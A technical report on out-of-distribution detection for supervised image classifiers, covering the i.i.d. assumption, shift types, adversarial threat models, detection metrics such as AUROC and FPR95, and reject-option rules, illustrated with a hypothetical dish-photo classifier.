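# Out-of-distribution detection for supervised classifiers under i.i.d., shifted and adversarial inputs

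## What the i.i.d. assumption promises, and what a detector adds

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding, for each input, whether it is enough like the training data for the classifier to be used on it. Developers ordinarily measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled examples they have set aside, and expect about the same accuracy in use. This expectation is sound if future inputs come from the same source as the examples. Detection is needed because the source can change, or someone can choose inputs to cause mistakes.

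Supervised classification starts from inputs, such as photographs, each paired with a label that names its class. A training procedure searches for a function from inputs to labels that makes few errors on these examples. The theory treats every example as a draw from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which fixes how often each combination of input X and label Y occurs. The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from P. Nobody knows P, so developers estimate the true error by counting mistakes on a test set kept out of training.

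The running example is an image classifier that sorts customers' photographs into ten kinds of dish and receives 100,000 inputs a day. It mislabels 500 of the 10,000 photographs in its test set, an error rate of 5%. Its owners would like to conclude that it will make about 5,000 mistakes a day.

### Independent, and identically distributed

The i.i.d. assumption justifies that conclusion. It holds that all examples, in training, testing and use, are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, says that without some such assumption "we would be dead in the water", because data from a distribution P need not carry any information about data from an unrelated distribution Q.

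If the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, each test example behaves like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. The test error is the average of n tosses. If the true error is e, the standard deviation of that average is √(e(1 − e)/n), which is at most √(0.25/n). Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* shows that about 10,000 test examples put the estimate within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence, whatever the true error is. At an error near 5%, the margin is a little under half a point, so the owners of the dish classifier can expect roughly 4,500 to 5,500 mistakes a day.

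That calculation relies on an approximation for large n, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need. By that inequality, the probability that the test error is below the error in use by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). About 15,000 examples are therefore enough for 95% confidence that the test error is no more than one percentage point too low. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out the proof, which also shows what each half of "i.i.d." contributes. The inequality requires only independence. Each example can have its own probability of error, and the average error will still, with high probability, be close to the mean of those probabilities. Identical distribution makes that mean equal to the error in use.

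Independence can fail without anyone noticing. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took brain scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and replaced the diagnoses with random labels, so that there was nothing to learn. They cut each scan into two-dimensional slices. Three networks reached test accuracies of 94 to 96% when the slices were split at random between training and test sets, but only 49 to 53%, about chance, when all of a person's slices were kept in the same set. Slices of one brain look alike, so a network that had memorised a person's label in training could reproduce it in the test. Splitting slices without regard to patient is hard to rule out in published work. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a systematic review, found that about 31% of the studies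 it covered used slices or patches, and that those studies seldom reported a split by patient.

Standard benchmarks have a milder form of the same fault. Much of the research on detectors uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, have near-duplicates in their training sets.

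Developers can also make a test set unreliable by reusing it too often. If they try many versions of a classifier and keep the one with the lowest test error, that error will tend to be too low, because they chose the classifier partly for its chance performance on that sample. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that such reuse, on its face, invalidates the statistical guarantee. The same problem arises when developers tune a detector's settings on the data they later use to evaluate it.

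Classifiers can lose accuracy even when researchers try to reproduce the original distribution. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reuse of the old test sets. For the dish classifier, even a three-point drop would raise the number of mistakes from 5,000 to 8,000 a day.

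Those researchers tried to keep the distribution the same, but Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) changed it on purpose in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained six networks to label faces as male or female. When the training images showed only black and blond hair and the test images showed other colours, average accuracy fell from 97.9% on held-out data to 87.8%. In another version, hair colour was correlated with the label during training, and the correlation changed in the test. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%, well below chance, even though held-out accuracy was higher than in the first version.

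### A closed set of classes

After a shift in hair colour, every image still has a correct label among the classifier's classes, but a classifier in use may also receive inputs that belong to none of them. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier will label the selfie as some food because of how it produces an answer.

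A network with ten classes computes ten numbers for each input, called logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, which yields ten positive probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, so it assigns every input to one of the ten classes. It can't give any probability to "none of these", because the probabilities of the ten classes already add up to 1.

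A selfie can still receive a high top probability, because softmax measures only how far each class's logit is from the others. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the top probability is 45%; if the tenth is 5, it is 94%. The classifier can therefore be nearly certain that a selfie is ramen when it looks only somewhat more like ramen than like the other nine dishes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that it misclassified.

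An obvious way to handle out-of-distribution inputs is to add an eleventh class for "anything else" to a ten-class classifier. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) objected in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that such a class would have to cover endlessly many things, and that a network able to learn them all might have to be very large. Later work has trained on samples of outliers, often with good results, but Yang and colleagues note that the results depend on how those samples relate to the outliers the classifier later receives.

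### The baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. A top softmax probability of 91% is useless as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, but it can still be informative if it is lower than the 99% that a typical, correctly classified input receives. Their method therefore ranks inputs by their top softmax probability, with no retraining.

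The paper appeared at a conference in 2017, and the field usually dates it to that year. Rejecting doubtful inputs was by then an old idea in statistics and machine learning. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper contributed the term "out-of-distribution detection" and a simple way to test for it, using one existing dataset as the familiar inputs and another as the foreign ones. The survey still described the paper's detection method as "nontrivial to surpass".

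From the start, Hendrycks and Gimpel combined two tasks: predicting whether the classifier will get an input wrong, and predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A bowl of pho that the dish classifier labels as ramen belongs to the first task, and a selfie that it labels as ramen belongs to the second. Both labels are wrong, but the classifier has a correct label only for the pho. The same ranking worked for both tasks, which is convenient but is also one reason people still conflate them.

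### Score, threshold and errors

A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score is a number computed for each input, with higher values for inputs more like the training data. The detector rejects any input whose score falls below the threshold and passes the rest to the classifier, whose answers it doesn't change. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from P and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from elsewhere. The detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an ID input that it rejects, such as a photograph of ramen that gets no answer. A missed detection is an OOD input that it accepts, such as the selfie classified as ramen. Raising the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms.

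Much of the literature describes these outcomes in the vocabulary of medical tests, which can easily confuse readers. Liang, Li and Srikant, like many others, count ID inputs as the "positive" class, so a "false positive" in their tables is an OOD input that the detector accepted as ID. Readers used to alarms would expect the term to mean an ID input flagged as OOD.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
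|---|---|---|
| ID input | correct ("true positive") | false alarm ("false negative") |
| OOD input | missed detection ("false positive") | correct ("true negative") |

Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A score unrelated to whether an input is ID or OOD has an AUROC of 50%, and a score that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 100%.

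Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both OOD inputs, while the one at 0.6 scores higher than only the one at 0.3. The ID input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. No threshold classifies all five inputs correctly, because any threshold low enough to accept the ID input at 0.6 also accepts the OOD input at 0.7.

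A detector in service has to run at one threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the small case, accepting at least 95% of three ID inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.6. At 0.6, the detector also accepts one of the two OOD inputs, and FPR95 is 50%. Swapping the names "positive" and "negative" leaves the AUROC unchanged, provided the sign of the score changes too. The swap does change FPR95, which would then be the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

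The baseline did well on images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 93% for telling correct answers from errors and 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. The baseline did worse when the out-of-distribution inputs were close to the in-distribution ones, with an AUROC of 75% for detecting newsgroup posts on subjects left out of training and 61% for telling weblog text from newspaper text.

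One of their speech experiments shows how detecting errors differs from detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Background noise raised the error rate of a network that recognised speech sounds only from 29.7% to 30.4%, so the noisy recordings contained few extra errors to catch. But the softmax baseline missed many of the out-of-distribution inputs. Across eight kinds of noise and one set of Chinese speech, its ranking distinguished these inputs from clean recordings with an average AUROC of only 80%, whereas an added module trained to spot distortion reached 97%.

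A detector can also have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested the baseline on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using cropped images from a reduced version of ImageNet as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%. Their method, ODIN, raised the AUROC by only 3.8 points, to 99.1%, but cut FPR95 to 4.3%, though they had tuned it on a sample of the same OOD images. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with random noise as the OOD inputs, the baseline had an AUROC of 81.8% and an FPR95 of 95.4%, so at that threshold it did no better than accepting 95% of all inputs at random.

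In the running example, a threshold that accepts 95% of dish photographs rejects 5,000 customers' photographs on a day when all 100,000 inputs are dishes. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the owners can estimate this false alarm rate from held-out dishes, but the assumption doesn't support any estimate of how many OOD images the detector will accept. If the baseline performed as it did on the cropped images, it would accept 347 of every 1,000 OOD images, and the classifier would label them as food. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of OOD inputs that the baseline accepted ranged from 12.3% for one kind of noise to 40.8% for shrunken photographs, and none of those datasets contains the selfies that the dish classifier will receive.

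## Identifying the setting: i.i.d., shifted or adversarial inputs

The owners of the dish classifier need to specify where OOD images come from before they can estimate missed detections. An image that doesn't show food may be one of a small but steady number of mistaken uploads, or an advertisement that somebody edited until the detector accepted it. The i.i.d., shift and adversarial settings are three assumptions about how the inputs the classifier receives in deployment are produced. This three-way division is not standard terminology, and other authors divide the settings differently.

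### Three assumptions about the test inputs

In every setting, developers train the classifier on labelled examples drawn independently from P(X, Y). The settings differ in the inputs x₁, …, xₘ that the classifier receives after training. Researchers call these test inputs, even in deployment.

In the i.i.d. setting, test inputs are independent draws from P. In the shift setting, they are independent draws from a single distribution Q that differs from P and doesn't depend on the trained classifier. In the adversarial setting, someone chooses the test inputs, and the choice of xⱼ may depend on the classifier, the detector, the training data, the earlier inputs and the answers they received. Such inputs need not be independent draws from any single distribution.

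| Setting | Who or what produces the test inputs | What the developers hold in advance | Identically distributed? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | the process that produced the training data | labelled examples from P | yes | yes |
| Shift | another process, indifferent to the classifier | labelled examples from P, sometimes unlabelled inputs from Q | with each other, but not with the training data | yes |
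| Adversarial | someone who may know the classifier and the detector | labelled examples from P and a threat model | not assumed | not assumed |

A threat model specifies what an adversary knows, wants and is allowed to change. It replaces a distribution because the developers have to reason about what the adversary could send, rather than sample the inputs that usually arrive.

An adversary can violate either assumption in "i.i.d.", and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example of each. Attackers can send unusual inputs, such as a doctored stop sign, so that the test inputs no longer follow the training distribution. They can also find a single input that causes a mistake and send it every time, so that the inputs are no longer independent.

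The setting depends on how an image came to be sent, so the image alone is not enough to identify it. A selfie that a customer uploads by mistake is a shifted input. The same selfie would be an adversarial input if someone had tried forty selfies and sent this one because the classifier labeled it as ramen.

A good test set also does not establish that the i.i.d. setting holds in use. Randomly splitting one collection makes the training and test sets match each other, but not necessarily what customers send later. Goodfellow notes that benchmark photographs tend to show their subjects clearly, while people with phones take odd pictures. For example, a strong vision model tagged Goodfellow's own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag only as "material".

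### When every input comes from P

Suppose customers upload only photographs of the ten dishes, just as they did when the owners collected the training data. No input is then OOD, so FPR95 cannot be computed. A detector can still be useful, because the classifier gets 5% of these photographs wrong. Dietterich's lecture series *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists several threats to a classifier's competence that can arise without any new class. An input may lie near the boundary between two classes, in a region where the training labels are unreliable, or in a region with few training examples.

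A selective classifier is one that may abstain, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Suppose the detector rejects the day's 5,000 lowest-scoring photographs, which include half of the day's 5,000 mistakes. Coverage is then 95%, and 2,500 of the 95,000 answers, or 2.6%, are wrong. The owners can estimate both figures from held-out photographs, since those and the day's photographs all come from P. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) deals with the harder case in which the detector has to reject both foreign inputs and difficult inputs from P.

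Images that show no dish can also be part of the i.i.d. setting, provided the training data contain them in the same way. Suppose 2% of uploads are of this kind, and the owners label a random sample of 10,000 recent uploads. About 200 will get the label "not a dish". Training data and future inputs then come from the same mixture:

P_mix = 0.98 P_dish + 0.02 P_other

The owners can train a classifier with eleven classes and test it like any other. The eleventh class has to cover only the non-dish images that customers send, about as often as they send them, rather than everything that isn't a dish. The owners can now also estimate missed detections, the share of these images that the classifier labels as food. With 200 such images in a test set, the estimate would be within about seven percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence.

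Few developers are in this position. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the research laboratory of the Royal Bank of Canada, explains that people usually turn to OOD detection because atypical inputs are rare and varied. If there were many of them, ordinary supervised learning would be enough. The labelled outliers must also resemble future ones, which Dietterich, Fern and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in Anomaly Detection*, call the assumption of a well-defined anomaly distribution. Repeated instances of a known machine failure satisfy this assumption. Dietterich and colleagues consider it risky when there is an adversary, when devices can fail in new ways, or when users' idea of an anomaly changes over time.

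In the usual research set-up, the test data contain outliers but the training data do not. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, write the test distribution as (1 − δ)P_in + δP_out, where δ is the share of OOD inputs. This mixture differs from P for any δ above zero, so it is a Q, and the problem belongs to the shift setting even if 98% of the inputs are ordinary. Developers who collect unlabelled inputs after deployment, as Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, also have a sample from this Q.

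### When the inputs come from a fixed Q

A detector usually judges one input at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a hypothesis test on a single observation. The null hypothesis is that x came from P, and the alternative is that it came from another distribution in a family of candidates. The detector rejects the input when it rejects the null hypothesis.

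In the shift setting, the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution Q, so developers can also test a whole batch for shift. Caron and colleagues prove that the probability that their batch test detects a real shift approaches 1 as the batch grows, provided Q stays far enough from P.

A shift that is hard to detect from one input can be easy to detect from many. Suppose a new camera makes dish photographs brighter by a tenth of a standard deviation, and brightness follows a normal distribution. A test on one photograph, set to flag 5% of the old ones, would flag about 6% of the new ones. A test on the average brightness of 1,000 photographs, with the same 5% false alarm rate, would detect the change about 94% of the time. It would show that the source had changed, but not which photographs to reject. The second test also requires the photographs to be independent. If all 1,000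 came from one customer's kitchen, their average brightness would mostly reflect the lighting there.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019, which has seen no COVID-19. Scans of patients with the new disease might each look normal but together form a suspicious cluster. The developers don't need to have the whole batch before the classifier starts work. They could, for instance, run a detector over each day's images and have people inspect the ones it rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that labelling a sample from Q may be impossible. On a messaging platform, privacy rules could prevent anyone from reading the messages that the classifier has to sort.

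A fixed Q is an idealisation. Dietterich generally assumes that the distribution of ordinary inputs is stable over time, but allows the distribution of anomalies to change. If the anomaly distribution changes slowly, last week's batch still gives some information about this week's inputs.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The probability of an input together with its label can be split in two ways:

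P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes how likely different inputs are, and P(Y) describes how common each class is. P(Y | X) gives the probability of each label for a given input, and P(X | Y) describes what the inputs in each class look like. The common types of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the dish classifier |
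|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | a new camera renders colours differently |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | customers order more ramen in winter |
| Semantic shift | the set of classes that occur | the classifier's list of labels | customers photograph an eleventh dish |
| Changed labelling rule | P(Y given X) | P(X) | the owners decide to count pho as ramen |

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, can change the best answer for a given photograph, which covariate shift by definition can't. Suppose a certain view of a noodle soup makes up 2% of ramen photographs, 1% of pho photographs and none of the photographs of other dishes. If ramen and pho are equally common, the probability that such a photograph shows ramen is two thirds. If pho becomes four times as common as ramen, the probability falls to one third, and the classifier should answer "pho".

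If each photograph could be of only one dish, each probability P(Y | X) would be 0 or 1 and would not change. The winter rush for ramen would then count as both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out this overlap and removes it by requiring that P(X | Y) also change in a covariate shift.

Label shift introduces no new kinds of input, but it can still change a detector's false alarm rate. If the detector rejects 2% of pizzas and 10% of stews, and customers send equal numbers of both, the false alarm rate is 6%. If stews become four fifths of the total, the rate rises to 8.4%, even though neither dish looks any different.

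Covariate shift can also occur without foreign inputs. If customers take more of their pictures in the evening, P(X) changes, but every evening photograph could have come from P, so the change can be detected only from a batch of photographs. Jaziri and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a covariate shift puts some test inputs in regions that the training distribution doesn't reach. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, work that offers guarantees under covariate shift often assumes the opposite, that Q puts no probability where P has none. Such a guarantee may therefore not apply to any of the shifts on which Jaziri and colleagues tested their detector.

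The type of shift also depends on what counts as the input. Suppose the classifier receives the photograph and the name of the restaurant, and more Vietnamese restaurants join the service. If the probability of each dish given both inputs stays the same, this is a covariate shift. For a classifier that receives only the photograph, the same event makes pho more likely for an ambiguous soup, so it isn't a covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines when a covariate shift remains one after information is removed from the input. This matters for detectors that compute their score from a few of the classifier's internal features.

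The term "label shift" has at least three meanings. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) uses it for a change in class proportions, as in the table. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift" and mean the arrival of new classes. Goldwasser and colleagues mean a change in the labelling rule itself. The formula doesn't always show which meaning an author intends. Yang and colleagues define OOD detection by the condition P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), which taken literally would include a change in class proportions alone, but their accompanying text makes clear that the OOD labels mustn't overlap with the training labels.

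### When someone chooses the inputs

A setting is adversarial, in the sense used here, when the attacker adapts to the detector; malice alone isn't enough. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask who moves first. If a spammer chooses a way of disguising advertisements without regard to the detector, the disguised advertisements follow a fixed distribution. The detector's owners can collect a sample and train on it, which puts them back in the shift setting or, with enough labelled examples, in the i.i.d. one. If the owners build the detector first and the spammer adapts to it, they have no static distribution to learn, because a new detector leads to new disguises.

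The difficulty of the defender's problem depends very much on who moves first. Goodfellow gives the example of text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. The CAPTCHA designers, who are trying to fool the network, move first, so whoever wants to read the words automatically can train a network on them. Networks have been able to read them since 2013. Goodfellow calls the problem "extremely difficult" when the defender has to move first.

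Most research on attacks relaxes only the "identically distributed" half of the i.i.d. assumption. In the usual test, as Goodfellow (2019) describes it in *A Research Agenda*, researchers draw images at random from a test set and look for the most damaging permitted change to each, so the starting images are still independent draws from P. A real attacker may be able to choose the starting image, and then doesn't need to change it. The attacker can submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then keep submitting that image.

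If the classifier's error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. In Goodfellow's example, the error rate is 2% and the attacker makes 10,000 submissions. The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, so the error rate under attack is 99.5%. For the dish classifier, with an error rate of 5%, about 20 attempts would be enough. The repeated photograph may show an ordinary bowl of pho, so a detector that evaluates one image at a time could have no basis for rejecting it.

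Whether an attacker can do this depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow contrasts two cases. A person who wears specially patterned glasses to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance risks arrest with every failure. People who post fake images from anonymous accounts can see which ones a detector flags and try again without penalty. But a guard at the entrance offers little protection if intruders can buy a copy of the same recognition system and practise on it beforehand.

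### Small changes and arbitrary inputs

Much of the literature restricts the attacker to small changes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial example as x′ = x + δ, where the size of the change δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget, and the classifier gives x′ a different label from x. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single colour value. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker may move each value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

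The restriction to small changes is mainly a convenience for researchers. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, so nobody has to relabel the altered image. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow describes this as a toy game for basic research, with little relevance to most practical security problems. He prefers to call any input adversarial if someone designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not it succeeds. If only successes counted, as in the formula above, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

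Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom that an attacker may have. In the two strictest cases, the attacker receives a random real image. In one, the attacker may alter it only in ways that people can't notice, and in the other, in any way that preserves its content. In the remaining three cases, the attacker may start from anything. The result must look like a real input in one case, must carry some particular content in another, and is unconstrained in the third. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know, researchers long concentrated on the two strictest cases and have only recently moved on to inputs that need only look real or carry a given content.

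People who attack working systems often don't need to be subtle. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily because viewers will put up with it. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a study of explicit images that spammers had disguised from automatic filters by methods such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. A classifier that withstands every change of 8/255 could still fail on such images.

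### How other authors divide the field

Yang and colleagues classify problems chiefly by what has changed, using four distinctions: whether the shift is covariate or semantic, whether the training data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify the ID inputs, and whether all observations are available from the start. The combinations yield five tasks, called anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection. They do not distinguish inputs by who produces them, and they treat adversarial examples as a kind of covariate shift.

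Dietterich and colleagues classify settings by the training data available to the developers. In the "supervised" setting, the training data include labelled anomalies. In the "clean" setting, anomalies appear only after training, and in the "unsupervised" setting, the training data contain unlabelled anomalies. In the 2021 lectures, Dietterich also distinguishes problems by where the foreign inputs come from. Training on handwritten digits and testing on a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing is an OOD problem, because the clothing comes from another dataset. Training on the digits 1 to 5 and testing on all ten is a novel category problem.

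Yang and colleagues regard these last two as the same problem, semantic shift, with different benchmark conventions. Dietterich thinks the difference matters. Images from separate datasets differ in their overall statistics, which makes the OOD version easier, and he says this version "rarely corresponds to a real-world use case", apart from changes in lighting, cameras and similar conditions. A high score on images from an unrelated dataset may therefore mislead developers who expect new dishes from the same customers.

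Goldwasser and colleagues use the division closest to the one in this report. They treat test inputs drawn independently from an arbitrary distribution Q separately from inputs chosen by an adversary who knows the trained classifier, and they let the classifier abstain in both cases. They do not distinguish between causes of the shift, such as a new camera or a new disease. They assume that one labelling rule covers every possible input and holds in both training and use. This assumption does not fit well when a classifier trained on ten dishes is shown an eleventh, since none of its labels is correct.

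Researchers often class adversarial examples as covariate shift. They fit the definition because a small perturbation changes P(X) but not the correct label. Jaziri and colleagues classify them this way, as do Karunanayake and colleagues, who still distinguish them by their malicious intent. *TASTE* (2026) gives adversarial examples their own category, alongside new datasets, corrupted images and geometric changes.

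This classification leaves out the attacker's ability to respond. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, for instance, makes its adversarial image sets from equal parts of the output of three standard attack algorithms. Once made, such a set is fixed. If nobody designed the images to evade the detector being tested, the detector is facing a shift, even if the results table labels the images adversarial. Gilmer and colleagues trace a cycle of failed defences to this confusion. Researchers proposed detectors that recognised the output of existing attacks, and others then broke many of these detectors with attacks that took them into account.

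### Mixed cases

Inputs in use often combine several kinds of change. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) describes such a mixture in one formula:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

In one of its experiments, 40% of the inputs are pictures of clothing, which the detector should reject, and 30% are corrupted handwritten digits, which the classifier should still recognise. The remaining 30% are ordinary digits. The mixture is a single fixed distribution Q, so this is the shift setting, although the right response depends on the component.

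Independence can also fail without an adversary. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies streams in which familiar and foreign objects arrive together in small batches and undergo the same changing conditions, such as the weather. In a dim restaurant, for example, photographs of ramen and selfies are both dark. A batch is then informative about current conditions but much less so about next month's, and margins of error that treat its images as independent will be too narrow.

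An adversary may also start from a foreign input. Karunanayake and colleagues call an image from an unknown class "adversarial OOD" if someone has altered it, for example to make the detector accept it. In other cases, only a small share of a stream may be adversarial. If 1,000 of the 100,000 daily uploads come from spammers, the owners need a threat model for those 1,000. They can still estimate the false alarm rate on the other 99,000, as long as they don't set the threshold on traffic that the spammers can influence.

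### Four versions of the dish classifier

The setting is i.i.d. when customers send photos of the same ten dishes, in the same proportions and taken with the same phones, as in the training data. The detector then only needs to flag photos that the classifier is likely to get wrong.

Suppose next that an update to the phone app changes how it processes pictures. This is covariate shift, as long as people would still give each picture the same label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* would call the shift global if the update affects every picture, and local if it affects only pictures taken in the dark. A local shift is easier to miss, because the unaffected pictures dilute it in any average over the whole batch.

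In the third version, restaurants introduce a dish that the classifier has never seen, which is semantic shift. The biological counterpart is an unknown species. Dietterich describes a project that met this problem when researchers tried to judge the health of streams by photographing and counting the insects in them. Their classifier was about 90% accurate on the 54 classes it knew, but the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and the nets also brought up stones, leaves and rubbish. In 2011 the researchers put the equal error rate for new classes at 20%. This is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed detections are equally frequent. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until they had solved the problem of detecting new classes.

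In the last version, a user wants the service to display a banned image, such as an advertisement for a betting site. The site's name must stay legible, but the user can change everything else, adding noodles, borders or coloured shapes until the detector accepts the picture. The user can then post it from a hundred accounts. The inputs are neither independent nor identically distributed, so the number of advertisements the detector stopped last month doesn't predict how many it will stop next month.

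### Questions that identify the setting

1. Could anyone who would gain from a mistake influence the inputs? If nobody could, the setting is i.i.d. or shifted.
2. Can that person adapt to the detector? If so, the setting is adversarial. If the inputs were settled beforehand and will stay as they are, a sample of them represents a fixed Q.
3. Can the attacker choose the starting image, retry after a failure and repeat a success? If so, error rates measured on randomly chosen starting images will be too low.
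4. Without an adversary, does a recent random sample of inputs match the training data, both in appearance and in the proportions of the classes? If it does, the i.i.d. setting is a reasonable assumption until the next change of camera, menu or customers.
5. If the training data include labelled outliers, do those come from the same source as the outliers in use, and in about the same proportion? If they do, developers can treat "other" as one more class.
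6. If the inputs have shifted, does each of them still have a correct label among the classifier's classes? Any that have none are a sign of semantic shift.

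## Deciding which inputs the detector should reject

Even when the owners of the dish classifier know where its inputs come from, they must still decide which ones the detector should reject. They may want it to reject photographs unlike the training data, photographs that show none of the ten dishes, or photographs that the classifier mislabels. Researchers have defined the detector's task in each of these ways, and a detector that does well under one definition can do badly under another.

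### Three targets

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. Under the distribution target, the detector should reject x if x comes from a distribution other than the training distribution P. Under the new-class target, it should reject x if y is not among the classes in the training data. Under the error target, it should reject x if f(x) ≠ y. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the inputs that a model gets right its scope, and the error target "out-of-model-scope" detection. Retraining the classifier can change which inputs the detector should reject under the error target, because only that target depends on f.

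The three targets can disagree about the same photograph. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on an ImageNet picture of an ostrich. A standard network trained on ImageNet labelled both versions correctly, with a confidence of about 100% before the zoom and 98% after. If the zoom counts as a change of distribution, the detector should reject the new version under the distribution target but accept it under the other two, because "ostrich" is a known class and the label is correct.

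The detectors' scores still fell. Before the zoom, three detectors newer than the softmax baseline (Energy, ViM and ReAct) each gave the ostrich a higher score than 99% of the images in a collection from new classes. After the zoom, those figures dropped to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%, while the top softmax probability still ranked the ostrich above 95.3% of the images. Whether the larger drops are a fault depends on which inputs the detector is meant to reject.

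| Photograph | Distribution target | New-class target | Error target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ramen, labelled ramen | accept | accept | accept |
| ordinary pho, labelled ramen | accept | accept | reject |
| ramen from a new camera, labelled ramen | reject | accept | accept |
| pho from a new camera, labelled ramen | reject | accept | reject |
| an eleventh dish, labelled ramen | reject | reject | reject |

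These disagreements can involve most of a classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 2,000 of the day's 100,000 uploads show no known dish and the classifier mislabels 5% of the other 98,000. It makes 6,900 mistakes, and a perfect new-class detector prevents 2,000 of them, or 29%. Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors by giving them the true ID and OOD labels. In their tests with new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. This share depends heavily on the proportion of new-class images in the test and rises with it.

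### Chow's rule

In the i.i.d. setting, the detector has inputs to reject only under the error target. It can't determine whether a particular answer is wrong, but it can act on the probability of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits the standard method to a 1970 paper by Chow.

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0, and an abstention c. The classifier's best answer for x is the class with the highest probability given x. The chance that this answer is wrong is the conditional risk:

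r(x) = 1 − max P(y | x), with the maximum taken over the known classes y

Answering on input x has an expected loss of r(x), and abstaining has a loss of c whatever the label. The total loss is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, so the best policy takes the action with the lower expected loss for each input. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when r(x) > c.

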